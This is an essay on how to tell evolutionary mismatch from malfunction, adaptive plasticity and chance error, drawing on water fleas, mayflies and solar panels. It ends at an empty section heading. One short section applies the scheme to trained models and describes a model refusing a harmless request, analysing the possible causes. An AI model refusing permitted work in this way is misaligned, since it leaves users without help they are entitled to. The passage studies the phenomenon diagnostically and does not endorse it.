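# Tests that separate mismatch from malfunction and adaptive plasticity, in organisms and in trained models

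## Three explanations of a harmful trait

Biologists have three broad explanations for why an animal does something that harms it. In a malfunction, or dysfunction, a mechanism cannot do what natural selection shaped it to do. In a mismatch, the mechanism works as it always did, but the surroundings have changed and its effects are now harmful. In adaptive plasticity, the animal is adjusting to hard conditions, and the harm is smaller than it would have been without the adjustment. Researchers face much the same choice of explanations when a trained AI model does something that harms its users. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A drug that repairs a broken receptor does nothing for an animal whose receptors are fine but whose food has changed, and suppressing a useful adjustment makes things worse.

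Obesity could result from malfunction, mismatch or adaptive plasticity, and an animal's weight alone doesn't show which. In a malfunction, the animal's hunger control is faulty. In a mismatch, the control works normally but the food is new. *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, by Bourrat and Griffiths, discusses one mismatch hypothesis, called protein leverage. Many animals, including humans, eat until they have had enough protein, so on a low-protein diet they also take in excess fat and carbohydrate. In one hypothetical case, a fall in protein's share of dietary energy from 14 to 12.5 per cent raises the intake of fat and carbohydrate by 14 per cent. This did little damage when fatty, starchy, low-protein foods were rare, but it may do a lot now that they are everywhere. Bourrat and Griffiths offer this as an illustration, since the causes of human obesity remain unsettled.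 In adaptive plasticity, the animal stores fat because its food supply has become unreliable. The extra weight slows it down but is better than starving.

### Selection, fitness and plasticity

Natural selection is a difference in reproductive success between organisms that differ in some heritable way. Futuyma (2004) stresses that survival alone is not enough, and the process involves no foresight. In his example, a mutation in the bacterium *E. coli* increases the activity of galactosidase, an enzyme that lets the cell use the sugar lactose. This speeds up cell division, so where lactose is plentiful the mutant's descendants come to outnumber the rest. An adaptation is a trait that selection built or kept in this way. Its selected effect is what the trait did that led selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a selected effect.

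An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup. Its phenotype is the shape, physiology and behaviour that its genes and circumstances produce together. Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different conditions, which biologists plot as a curve called a reaction norm. A constitutive trait comes out the same in all normal conditions. Plasticity need not be useful. Weiss (2019), in *Sensory Ecology of Predator-Induced Phenotypic Plasticity*, notes that temperature can alter a phenotype simply by changing how fast enzymes work, and that scarce nutrients can affect growth. Plasticity is adaptive only when the change improves the outcome under the conditions that triggered it.

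Fitness is reproductive success, which can be expected or realised. Expected fitness is the average number of offspring that a genotype or phenotype would leave across all the conditions its population meets, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If condition *i* has frequency *p*ᵢ and yields *w*ᵢ offspring, expected fitness is the sum of *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ over all conditions. Realised fitness is the number of offspring one individual actually has. Bourrat and Griffiths illustrate the difference with an old philosophical example in which a falling tree crushes one of two identical organisms. The crushed organism has lower realised fitness than the other but the same expected fitness, because nothing in its phenotype made it more likely to be hit. Selection tracks expected fitness, so low realised fitness in one individual is weak evidence that something is wrong with its design.

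### Four ways of going wrong

The three explanations leave out a case that resembles each of them. The philosophers Matthewson and Griffiths (2017) include it in a scheme in *Biological Criteria of Disease*. They argue that an organism can be in a pathological state only if something has gone wrong for it from a purely biological point of view. On their account, biology has two standards for judging this. One looks backward to evolutionary history, meaning what a trait was selected to do and in what setting, and the other looks forward to reproductive success. Together, the standards yield four ways of going wrong, which Veit (2021) sets out and defends in *Biological normativity*.

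Mechanism failure is the simplest of the three explanations. Mice of the db/db strain become obese because their receptors for leptin, a hormone that helps control hunger, are faulty. A different environment would not give them working receptors. A patient with carbon monoxide poisoning may be far sicker than the mice, yet every mechanism in the patient's body may be working as selection shaped it, in air they did not evolve to handle. Matthewson and Griffiths classify this as a case of an abnormal environment, along with the male glow-worm that cannot find a mate in a brightly lit town. The glow-worm's mate-finding mechanism is intact but is operating outside the range of conditions for which it evolved.

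An environment can also be harsh without being new. A common monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and sets fewer seeds than members of its species on better ground. The species has always encountered poor ground, and flowering early secures at least some seed there. This is a case of adaptive plasticity because the plant does as well as it can in those conditions.

The water flea *Daphnia cucullata* provides an example of what Veit calls a heuristic failure. Fleas whose mothers met many predators develop with defensive armour already in place. The armour has drawbacks, and sometimes the predators never come. Something similar may happen in people. Those born in cold climates develop fewer sweat glands, which can be a disadvantage if they later move somewhere hot.

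| Case | Does the mechanism work? | Did ancestors live in such conditions? | Does the phenotype suit the conditions? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| db/db mouse | No | Makes no difference | No | Malfunction |
| Glow-worm under street lamps | Yes | No | No | Mismatch |
| Monkey flower on poor ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adaptive plasticity |
| Armoured flea, no predators | Yes | Yes | No | Chance error of a good rule |

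Schwartz objects that disease requires something wrong *with* the organism, not merely something going wrong *for* it, and that only mechanism failure qualifies. Veit replies that biologists do use the wider range of judgements. The disagreement matters little for diagnosis, because the glow-worm's trouble has a different cause from the mouse's whether or not the glow-worm counts as diseased, and Schwartz's objection depends on that same difference. The classes overlap at the edges, and Matthewson and Griffiths don't claim that their list is complete or that its entries are mutually exclusive.

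### The water flea's mistake

The flea's armour in a pond without predators could look like either a broken switch or an outdated adaptation. Biologists know the switch well. Laforsch and Tollrian (2004), in *Inducible Defenses in Multipredator Environments*, raised a single clone of *D. cucullata* so that genetic differences could not explain the results. In the beakers with predators, a fine mesh separated them from the fleas and let only chemicals through. Among fleas between 0.6 and 0.8 millimetres long, the helmet was 14 per cent of body length in clean water and about 30 per cent in water shared with phantom midge larvae. Two other predators, a copepod and a larger predatory crustacean, had similar effects.

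The helmets also protected fleas of that size from midge larvae. The larvae ate the flea in 63 per cent of attacks on ordinary fleas and 32 per cent of attacks on helmeted ones. Among fleas longer than 0.8 millimetres, the figures were 47 and 7 per cent. The smallest fleas gained no measurable protection.

The flea's cue is also reliable. In the related species *D. pulex*, Weiss explains, midge larvae release the signal, fatty acids joined to the amino acid glutamine, as they digest their prey. A feeding larva cannot easily stop producing it. But the chemical indicates that predators are feeding now, while the flea's armour has to protect it later.

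How much an unneeded helmet harms the flea is less certain. *Uncovering Ultrastructural Defences in Daphnia magna* lists four conditions for a defence of this kind to evolve: predation that varies and is sometimes strong, a reliable signal, a defence that protects, and a defence that does more harm than good when no predator is around. Without the last condition, the defence might as well be permanent. But *Fighting parasites and predators* points out that many experiments have found only weak or negligible harm, at least in comfortable laboratory conditions. Laforsch and Tollrian measured the helmet's benefit but not its harm. The philosophers' flea therefore illustrates a type of error clearly, but it assumes a harm that is plausible and hard to measure.

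Some invented numbers show why the error is no defect. Let a flea leave this many offspring:

| | Predators come | No predators come |
|---|---|---|
| With armour | 30 | 40 |
| Without armour | 10 | 50 |

Suppose that half of all ponds carry the chemical, and that predators later arrive in 80 per cent of those ponds and 20 per cent of the others. Fleas that grow armour only when they detect the chemical average 37 offspring, compared with 35 for fleas that always grow it and 30 for fleas that never do. Following the cue is the best rule available, but one flea in ten still grows armour where no predators come and has 40 offspring instead of 50, and another one in ten meets predators unarmoured. A flea would have to know the future to avoid both mistakes, and it would then average 40 offspring.

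So the needlessly armoured flea has low realised fitness in its pond, even though it follows the rule that maximises expected fitness. Nothing in it has malfunctioned, because the switch responded to the chemical as selection shaped it to. Nor is this evolutionary mismatch, because ponds with misleading traces of predators were always part of the environment in which the switch evolved. The flea already lives in its ancestral environment, so returning it there would not help.

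### Three kinds of mismatch

Biologists do call the flea's predicament a "mismatch", which can cause confusion. Bourrat and Griffiths trace this confusion to two research traditions that came to share the term. Evolutionary biologists had long written about adaptive lag, in which selection fails to keep up with a changing environment. Medical researchers studying how early life affects later health wanted a word for a body that had prepared for an environment it did not encounter. Each group had a theory of type 2 diabetes. Under the "thrifty genotype" hypothesis of 1962, the cause is genes adapted to ancestral diets. Under the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis of 1992, the cause is development, because a fetus with an ill-nourished mother builds a metabolism suited to scarcity and becomes prone to diabetes if it grows up with plenty of food.

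To claim a mismatch is to compare how well a phenotype does in its actual environment with how well it would do in a reference environment. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) sorts these claims by the reference environment and the version of fitness used in the comparison.

In simple evolutionary mismatch, a constitutive trait has lower expected fitness in the new environment than in the earlier one to which selection adapted it. Griffiths and Bourrat give the thrifty genotype as an example. They treat the earlier environment, called the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, as a weighted summary of all the environments a population occupied while the trait evolved, rather than a single place and time. That summary is often hard to work out, but it is easier when a condition stayed roughly constant through human evolution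 and its later change was recorded, as when rich countries nearly eliminated parasitic gut worms.

Evolutionary developmental mismatch occurs when a plastic trait depends on a cue that no longer predicts what it used to. Infants form taste preferences partly from flavours in milk. Formula lacks the flavours of vegetables, so a formula-fed infant may learn to avoid vegetables. In the invented pond, suppose a pollutant scrambles the predators' chemical signal. Predators are as common as before, and fleas still grow armour in half of all ponds, but no longer specifically in the half with predators. Under the old rule, expected fitness falls from 37 offspring to 32.5, which is lower than if fleas always grew armour, so selection would begin to favour a different rule.

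The original flea is a case of simple developmental mismatch. Its plastic mechanism suits its environment, but the cue is imperfect, and the flea loses realised fitness compared with another patch of the same environment where an armoured flea would have thrived. "Chance error of a good rule" is a safer name, because it reserves "mismatch" on its own for harm that depends on a changed environment. The same distinction applies on shorter timescales. A burst of stress hormone in a safe place may be a false alarm from a well-tuned system, or a sign that modern surroundings trigger the system too often.

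A single case seldom shows which explanation is correct. The thrifty phenotype can belong to either developmental class, depending on whether modern life systematically misleads the fetus or whether the cues have always misled some fetuses. Children conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 later had high rates of obesity, diabetes and heart disease, and Matthewson and Griffiths classify their case as a good bet that failed. A single armoured flea in a pond without predators is just as ambiguous, and it would look the same if the switch that triggers its armour were stuck on. Telling the explanations apart takes an experiment, or a comparison of how often the cue misleads now with how often it did before.

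### The same question about a trained model

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. The training reward is the score that training increased, which may differ from what the designers wanted. The training distribution is the range of situations on which the model was trained, together with their frequencies. Training reward corresponds roughly to fitness, and the training distribution resembles the weighted summary that defines an organism's earlier environment.

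Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, sort the failures of people and machines in a related way. An agent may be solving the wrong problem, living in the wrong environment, or computing a wrong solution to the right problem because the exact one is out of reach. Its hardware may also be faulty. Their examples of the wrong environment include chicks and language models. In one experiment, a food cup retreated from approaching chicks at twice their speed and came towards them when they walked away. The chicks' built-in habit of approaching food, useful everywhere else, kept them from reaching it. Some language models judged one sentence to be the negation of another merely because it contained an extra word, a rule that usually worked in the training data because the extra word was usually "not".

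A model might refuse a harmless request for several reasons. It may be unable to understand the language of the request, which is a malfunction in the sense of a missing ability. The refusal is a mismatch if the model understands the request, but such wording nearly always came from people with bad intentions in training and no longer does among its present users. If the wording is ambiguous and refusing is the best policy on average, the refusal is a chance error in this user's case. If an earlier message said that the user was a young child, the refusal may be a sensible adjustment.

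The parallel between organisms and models is incomplete, however, because a model's designers have intentions and natural selection has none. A model can therefore work flawlessly in exactly the situations it was trained on, earn the highest possible training reward, and still harm its users because its designers chose the reward badly. Schulz and Dayan would classify this as solving the wrong problem, but none of Matthewson and Griffiths's four ways of going wrong covers it.

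## The criteria for mismatch and the disputes over them

Mismatch is easy to claim because almost every modern ailment coincides with something new about modern life, but it is hard to establish, and critics have dismissed many mismatch hypotheses as "just-so stories". In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, and they set out the evidence needed to test a claim of mismatch. Their text circulated as a white paper for over a decade before a journal published it, so some objections to it predate the published version.

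### What a mismatch claim has to show

On their account, every mismatch claim has three terms: the trait (T), the earlier environment in which it evolved (E1), and the new environment in which it does worse (E2).

Their clearest example is an insect that mistakes solar panels for water. Adult aquatic insects look for water to lay their eggs in, but many settle on panels or glass buildings instead and leave no descendants. In 2010, Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. They measured the light reflected by panels and by water, and gave several species a choice of surfaces. The panels were a stronger stimulus than water, and the insects preferred them and laid eggs on them. So T is attraction to polarised reflections, E1 is the surface of natural water, and E2 is the man-made surface. The finding also led the team to a cheap remedy,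 white borders that made the panels far less attractive.

A complete case, for Lloyd and colleagues, would contain:

- the population that evolved in E1 and now lives in E2
- a trait that researchers can measure in individuals
- evidence that offspring inherit the trait
- the selection pressures in E1 and the trait's consequences there
- the trait's consequences in E2, and the feature of E2 that does the damage
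- the mechanism that connects the trait to its consequences in each environment

They treat confirmation as a matter of degree. A suggestive case has a plausible population and trait, some sign of harm in E2, and some reason to think the trait existed in E1 without doing that harm. Each further item strengthens the case.

Picking the trait can be difficult. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits that hardens arteries, may hardly have existed before farming, so the disease can't be a trait that evolved in E1. T has to be some set of older traits that produces the disease under modern conditions, and researchers have to find out which. The trait is much easier to pick in the case of RuBisCO, the enzyme that fixes most of the carbon in living things. The enzyme evolved when the atmosphere lacked oxygen and has stayed the same, but oxygen now reacts with it in a damaging way. Organisms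 kept the enzyme and evolved other traits that limit the damage, so the mismatch never went away.

Evidence about inheritance is easy to misread because strong directional selection uses up heritable variation. A trait that shows no heritability today may have had plenty while it was evolving. A good case for adaptation also doesn't always need genetic detail. The insects' attraction to water is complex and essential for reproduction, and Lloyd and colleagues accept this as enough evidence that it is an adaptation.

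E1 also differs from trait to trait. For the insects, E1 still exists in any pond. For tanning, it is the yearly change in sunlight rather than a place. Skin that darkens with the seasons suits people who are always outdoors, but someone who works inside for months and then spends a day on the beach gets burnt.

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, use a shorter list of criteria for human disease, which they credit to earlier work. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. An environmental variable that differs between the two should account for it. The change in that variable should produce the condition through a molecular or physiological mechanism.

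Heart disease fits the criteria of frequency and environmental cause well. It is rare in subsistence-level societies, whose members get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in post-industrial ones. That comparison is weak on its own, because the societies also differ in sanitation, medical care and age structure. But people in industrial countries who are about as active as subsistence-level people have similarly low rates of heart disease. This makes inactivity a good candidate for the cause, although active people may also be healthier for other reasons. Some physiological evidence also supports it, since exercise makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation. The kind of genetic evidence that Lea and colleagues would most like to have is much scarcer.

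They also caution that no living society is ancestral, because every human group has been through constant changes of culture and ecology. Subsistence-level groups are a stand-in for E1 that shares some of its conditions, such as unprocessed food, hard physical work and little medical care.

### Did the trait have to be useful?

Birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammalian predators. Perhaps fearlessness was beneficial, because a bird that isn't always on watch can do other things. Or perhaps it was neutral, and fear was lost through mutations that selection no longer removed, as eyesight is in cave animals. Either way, fearlessness is disastrous once predators arrive. The older idea of adaptive lag covers only the case in which fearlessness was beneficial. Lloyd and colleagues count both cases as mismatch, and also include traits that were already harmful in E1 and do a different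 kind of harm in E2.

This is a sensible choice for diagnosis, because researchers may never learn which history the birds had, and removing the predators helps in either case. But if the birds' fear decayed, it is unclear why that shouldn't count as a malfunction.

*Evolution, dysfunction and disease* suggests an answer. It defends a version of the selected-effects view in which a trait's function depends on the selection that has maintained it recently, not on its distant past. A fear response that selection stopped maintaining long ago no longer has a function, so the fearless bird is not malfunctioning.

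This answer implies that a trait loses its function gradually, at no definite time. The philosopher Christopher Boorse raised this problem with moths whose pale colour hid them on clean bark until industrial pollution blackened the trees. He asked how long the trees must stay black before paleness is no longer "for" camouflage. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* replies that there is no sharp answer and need not be one, just as there is no natural body-mass cut-off for diagnosing obesity. E1 can also shade gradually into E2 from place to place, so some populations will be only partly mismatched. Among the cane toads invading Australia, for example, selection favours large, fast-moving toads with weakened immune systems at the frontier and disfavours them in the settled populations behind it.

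### Fitness or welfare

Lloyd and colleagues usually measure harm as lost fitness but also allow welfare as a measure. A disease that begins late in life may have almost no effect on reproduction and still be worth curing. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that researchers in evolutionary medicine may speak of welfare to the public, but their explicit definitions and models consistently use fitness.

Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, shows how little a change in health can affect fitness. Breast cancer may be more common now partly because women have fewer children, have them later and go through more menstrual cycles, but a cancer that appears after a woman's reproductive years may hardly change her fitness. Short sight probably reduces fitness little where people can get glasses. A childless woman of 30 who has been sterilised, and who is an only child of only children, has a fitness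 of about zero whether her health improves or collapses. Morris concludes that medicine should often use mismatch as a heuristic, because looking at how modern environments differ from ancestral ones narrows the search for treatments even when nobody has shown that the condition reduces fitness.

To tell the explanations apart, using the same measure in E1 and E2 matters more than which measure is used. Selection favoured traits that helped ancestors reproduce, including some that were unpleasant. Cosmides and Tooby (1999), in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, point out that mechanisms performing their evolved function may cause disturbing outcomes, and that many malfunctions are harmless or even welcome. A researcher who measures fitness in E1 and distress in E2 could therefore find a "mismatch" in a trait that was just as distressing in E1.

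### The historical environment or the best one

Reconstructing E1 is laborious. In *Stranger in a strange land*, Morris (2018) proposes instead to define mismatch as the gap between an organism's actual environment and its optimal one, in which its fitness would be as high as its physiology allows.

Bourrat and Griffiths object that this makes nearly everything mismatched. Most plants would grow better with more nitrogen, so the world's rainforests would count as badly mismatched to the soils in which they evolved. By their account, Morris anticipates the objection and notes that the benefit of improving any one condition eventually levels off, so optimal environments can exist. The benefit does level off, but usually only at conditions far better than any an organism meets in nature.

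Their other, more damaging objection is that mismatch on Morris's definition no longer explains why an organism is doing badly. The historical definition gives an explanation, which is that the organism was adapted to E1 and the world changed faster than it could adapt. On Morris's definition, "mismatched" just means that the organism is doing worse than it might, which is what needed explaining.

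The optimal standard would also count malfunction, plasticity and bad luck as mismatch, so it could not be used to tell them apart in diagnosis. The monkey flower on poor ground would do better on rich ground, so it is mismatched by Morris's definition, as is the needlessly armoured water flea. Even the mouse with faulty leptin receptors may qualify, because some other environment may suit it better than its cage.

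The historical standard separates these cases only if researchers apply it to populations, and Lloyd and colleagues do not always do so. They describe an aquatic insect species that has always lived among ponds with fish and ponds without. The adults are good at avoiding fish but not perfect, so in every generation some lay their eggs in the wrong pond and lose their larvae. Lloyd and colleagues call these individuals as mismatched as the island birds, though they then set such cases aside. But because the mix of ponds has never changed, these losses are chance errors of a good rule, like the flea's.

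The same gap affects their reading of the Dutch famine. They offer two possible explanations for the later ill health of people who were in the womb during it. Hunger may have disrupted their development, or a plastic mechanism may have worked normally in an abnormal episode. Food before birth had reliably predicted food later in life, and a seven-month famine broke that link. Bourrat and Griffiths point out that this leaves out the ordinary error of an imperfect cue, which would have misled some fetuses even in E1.

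### Novelty without harm

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch as any deviation in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it worse at producing them. He argues that mismatch does not have to be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms whose function is to escape from cats. In a house without cats, those mechanisms never perform their function, so the mice are mismatched even though they are better off without cats.

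He wants a neutral definition because one that mentions only harm leaves out possible benefits. Living indoors, for example, makes some people more liable to sunburn but may still be good for them on the whole. Some researchers also hold that general intelligence evolved to deal with novelty, including new opportunities, and they could not state that hypothesis if novelty were harmful by definition.

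Bourrat and Griffiths reply that the mouse is coping well. It isn't frightened, so it avoids the harm that fear does. Mice in safe surroundings also develop lower levels of stress hormones and explore more. And mice have always lived in some places with cats and some without, so a safe house is part of their E1. Cofnas's definition gives odder results with food. An animal that found a single new food that met all its dietary needs would be severely mismatched, because its mechanisms for balancing one food against another would go unused.

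Part of this quarrel is about words. Cofnas uses "mismatch" and "novelty" as synonyms, and his arguments show mainly that biologists need a neutral term, which "novelty" already is. Anyone trying to explain a harm has a harm to start from in any case. The real difficulty for diagnosis is what else his definition takes in. He divides mismatches into four types. A new environment may:

- stop a trait from developing, as the drug thalidomide in the womb stops arms and hands from growing properly
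- leave the trait intact but useless, as soot did to the pale moths' camouflage
- supply a misleading cue, as when a bacterium that follows the earth's magnetic field down to oxygen-poor water finds itself in the other hemisphere, where the same pull leads up
- disrupt the response itself, as when an indoor cat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish

Showing that a new environment caused a harm is not enough to show that the organism's mechanisms still work. The moth's and the bacterium's mechanisms do work, but the child whose hands never formed would be no better able to grasp things in an ancestral environment. Thalidomide would still pass the three tests of Lea and colleagues, since the defects are more common where pregnant women take the drug, the drug accounts for them, and it acts through the body's development. Lea and colleagues partly guard against this by looking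 for genes with a history of selection.

### What the part does on its own

To check whether a mechanism works, one has to know which of its effects to check. Hearts pump, move blood and bring oxygen to the brain, and selection favoured them for all three effects. If a clot blocks an artery, blood stops circulating even though nothing is wrong with the heart.

Fagerberg (2024), in *A Domino Theory of Disease*, addresses this by building on work by the philosophers Neander and Garson. A part's most proximal function is the selected effect that it can produce more or less on its own, and through which it contributes to all its other selected effects. For the heart, that is pumping. A part malfunctions only when it does not or cannot perform its most proximal function. If it performs that function but a more distant benefit does not follow, the part is not malfunctioning.

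Fagerberg then distinguishes two kinds of environmental mismatch. In a fuel failure, the environment lacks something that the part needs to perform its proximal function at all. Her example is lungs without breathable air. In a signal failure, the part's function is to respond to some input, and the environment supplies the wrong one. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large, suitably moving object it meets. If that object is a fox, the imprinting mechanism has done what selection shaped it to do, but the gosling gets none of the usual benefits.

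Mismatch requires that the harm come about through the trait in question. Suppose a gosling imprints on its mother and a farmer then takes her away. The gosling loses the benefits of attachment because of a novel environment, but the imprinting mechanism is not mismatched, because it made its full contribution. The classification also depends on which part is being assessed. An overactive vagus nerve, which helps set the heart rate, can slow the heart too much. The nerve is malfunctioning, but the heart is responding correctly to a bad signal from inside the body.

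Mismatch and malfunction overlap awkwardly in this account. Lungs without air cannot perform their proximal function, so by Fagerberg's definition they seem to be malfunctioning as well as mismatched. She accepts that a mismatch can be the current cause of a current malfunction. For diagnosis, it is more useful to distinguish an inability that ends when the fuel returns from one that persists, and to call only the persistent kind a malfunction.

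### Putting the earlier environment back

That distinction suggests a test. If a harm arises only because E2 lacks a fuel or supplies a false signal, then restoring the fuel or the true signal, and changing nothing else, should end it. This would not repair a broken part. For example, distant primate ancestors of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C, presumably because their diet was full of it, and sailors on long voyages without fruit or vegetables got scurvy. Fresh fruit and vegetables cure it without restoring the rest of E1, and a cure that restores only one feature also identifies what was wrong with E2.

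Fagerberg's own example of a fish shows where the test fails. A fish's brain soon stops working out of water for lack of oxygen, which is a fuel failure. The lack of oxygen soon damages the tissue too. Returning the fish to water ends the mismatch, but its brain still doesn't work. Someone who saw only this last step would correctly diagnose a malfunction but miss its cause.

An organism can fail the restoration test without any malfunction, because some effects of development are irreversible. Cofnas describes a hand-reared jackdaw that courted humans when it reached sexual maturity, because imprinting happens during a critical period and does not reverse. Its imprinting mechanism never malfunctioned, but by then it was too late for the company of other jackdaws to help. So a failed restoration is weak evidence of malfunction unless the earlier environment was restored in time to affect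 development. Often that means raising new individuals in E1 rather than returning existing ones to it.

A successful restoration can also mislead if it only makes conditions easier. Fertiliser would help the monkey flower on poor ground, and glasses help a short-sighted person without changing their eyes, but neither result is evidence of mismatch. The experimenter has to put back something that E1 had and E2 lacks, or remove something that only E2 has.

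Even a well-timed and well-chosen restoration identifies only mismatch. Malfunction, adaptive plasticity and chance error each need a further check. To detect a malfunction, researchers can supply the part with its fuel and proper signal and test its proximal function. To detect adaptive plasticity, they can block the response and see whether the outcome gets worse. Cosmides and Tooby describe how, during some infections, the body withholds iron from bacteria that need it, which shows up as anaemia. Doctors who took the low iron for a defect prescribed supplements and made the infections worse. Similarly, bringing down a fever can prolong an illness by a few days. To detect a chance error, researchers need many cases, because a rule that fails one individual should still do better on average than the alternatives.

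The predictions in the table are inferred from these definitions, not taken from any one study. They assume that restoration changes only what is new about E2, and that a malfunction has an internal cause such as a mutation. When the new environment itself causes the malfunction, as it does in the fish, individuals that stay in E1 remain well, and damaged ones do not recover when they return to it.

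| Explanation | In E1 | In E2 | After restoration of E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Harm occurs, because the part cannot perform its proximal function | Harm usually occurs, though E2 may ease or worsen it | Harm continues until something repairs the part |
| Mismatch | Little or none of this harm | Harm is more common or more severe among individuals with the trait | Harm stops, unless E2 has left lasting damage or fixed the individual's development |
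| Adaptive plasticity | Harm occurs under hardship, and individuals without the response do worse | The same, wherever E2 brings the same hardship | No change while the hardship lasts |
| Chance error of a good rule | Harm occurs at a steady rate | The same rate, as long as the cue is as reliable as before | No change in the rate |

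## Experiments that restore the earlier environment

A restoration test is easiest to run on animals whose earlier environment still exists nearby. Some aquatic insects mistake solar panels for water, and a stream and a shiny man-made surface can lie a few metres apart. Researchers worked out which feature of the new surfaces attracts these insects, then removed it. In studies of people, researchers have usually had to change many conditions at once, or have started only after the harm was done.

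### Finding the cue

Mayflies near Budapest used to lay eggs on a dry asphalt road beside the mountain creek they came from. A single female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the road died. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) rejected two explanations that entomologists had assumed. They rejected the idea that mayflies use roads as landmarks for their mating swarms, because mayflies normally lay on water and not on landmarks. They also rejected the idea that wet asphalt attracts mayflies by shining like water, because the asphalt was completely dry.

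The team suspected that polarised light attracted the mayflies to the road. Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Smooth water and smooth, dark roads both polarise reflected light horizontally. To test the idea, the team laid sheets of different materials on the asphalt at dusk, varied their positions at random, and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each sheet in 30 seconds.

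On one May evening, 14 such counts totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess alone did not explain the attraction. In a test with another species, black plastic drew 241 landings and matt black cloth drew one, which ruled out darkness alone. A slightly shiny black cloth, which polarised light weakly, came in between, with 38 landings to the plastic's 217. The team found no difference in temperature between the sheets, so heat could not explain the choice.

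Kriska and colleagues also saw females fly back and forth just above the asphalt, facing the breeze and dipping to touch the surface, as they do over water before laying. Males touched the asphalt as they touch water. On the same evenings, mayflies did the same over the creek, successfully. These observations matter as much for the diagnosis as the choice tests do. The mechanism that detects horizontally polarised light and starts egg-laying there worked as it should in both places, but the result was fatal only on the road.

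### Taking the cue away

Horváth and colleagues (2010) tried to make such surfaces less attractive by dividing them with white, which reflects unpolarised light. They compared a plain shiny black surface with one divided by white tape, and an all-black solar panel with a white-framed panel whose small cells had white margins. Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels* summarises their results. The figures show how many times more insects the plain version attracted.

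| Insects | Plain black surface against taped surface | All-black panel against white-gridded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Caddis flies | 26.5 | – |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Horseflies | – | 8.7 (touch-downs) |

Lloyd and colleagues report that white borders made solar panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. That range matches the results for the taped test surfaces. The difference between real panels was smaller, but still large for a change that reduced the gridded panel's performance by only about 1.8 per cent.

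White lines remove something that only E2 has, a large dry surface that polarises light as water does, but they don't restore E1. An experimenter can also do the reverse and add the polarisation cue. In *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces*, a matt black surface did not attract horseflies, but the same kind of surface did when covered with smooth glass, which polarises the light it reflects. This result helps rule out the possibility that the white lines worked only because insects dislike white.

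It is less clear why the lines work. Lloyd and colleagues infer that the insects' eyes evolved to find fairly large bodies of water, so small patches don't trigger a response. Alternatively, insects may judge a surface by how much of it polarises light, regardless of how those parts are arranged. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects*. On six evenings they put seven black trays of oil beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. White lines covered 0, 2.2, 6.5 or 11 per cent of each tray. In some trays the lines divided the black area into separate pieces, and in others they covered the same percentage of the tray without dividing it.

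The trays caught 810 flies, of which 531 were long-legged flies. Covering 2.2 per cent of the surface with white cut the catch of long-legged flies by 57.6 per cent, and it made no difference whether the lines divided the surface. This favours the second idea, though not decisively. Among the trays that had some white, more white did not significantly reduce the catch, so the result depends heavily on the comparison with the all-black tray. Dividing the surface reduced the catch of other aquatic flies at 2.2 per cent white but raised it at 6.5 per cent. The trays caught too few mayflies to test either idea.

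### When the cue is only weakened

Anti-reflective coatings appear to be another way to reduce the cue, but only from some viewing directions. Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016), in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, compared coated and uncoated glass over a black backing. They assumed that a horsefly or mayfly takes a surface for water when more than 15 per cent of the reflected light is polarised and the angle of polarisation is within 10 degrees of horizontal. In sunshine, polarisation from the uncoated surface exceeded insects' usual thresholds from all four viewing directions. The coated surface polarised light strongly only when the sun was in front of or behind the viewer.

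The insects' responses largely followed from this. Over 11 warm, sunny days on a Hungarian horse farm, horseflies were less attracted to the coated surface. The team tested mayflies and midges in the shade at dusk, when the coating made less difference to polarisation. The coated surface attracted as many midges as the uncoated glass, and mayflies preferred the coated one. Száz and colleagues used only one surface of each kind, so an unnoticed peculiarity of either one could have affected the counts.

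The coating weakened the polarised-light cue without removing it, so someone who used it as a restoration test for mayflies might have wrongly concluded that polarised light was not the cause of their trouble. Before taking a failed restoration as evidence against mismatch, researchers need to measure the feature they meant to change and confirm that it changed enough for the animal to notice.

A rougher surface may remove more of the cue. The experiments in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* used black plastic moulded with the texture of a rose petal, which scatters light in many directions. One comparison surface had the same texture under a sheet of glass. This is a good control because the glass restores the polarised reflection without changing the texture underneath.

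These experiments measure attraction rather than harm. According to Enviweb, the 2010 study did not examine effects on reproduction or predation. The insects in the coating experiments laid no eggs on the test surfaces. Forgan and colleagues say that nobody had yet tested how attractive solar panels are in the landscapes where they stand, and that many panels already have non-polarising grid lines for engineering reasons. There is very good evidence that the insects respond normally to a false cue, but we don't know how much solar panels reduce their populations.

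### Seven weeks of hunting and gathering

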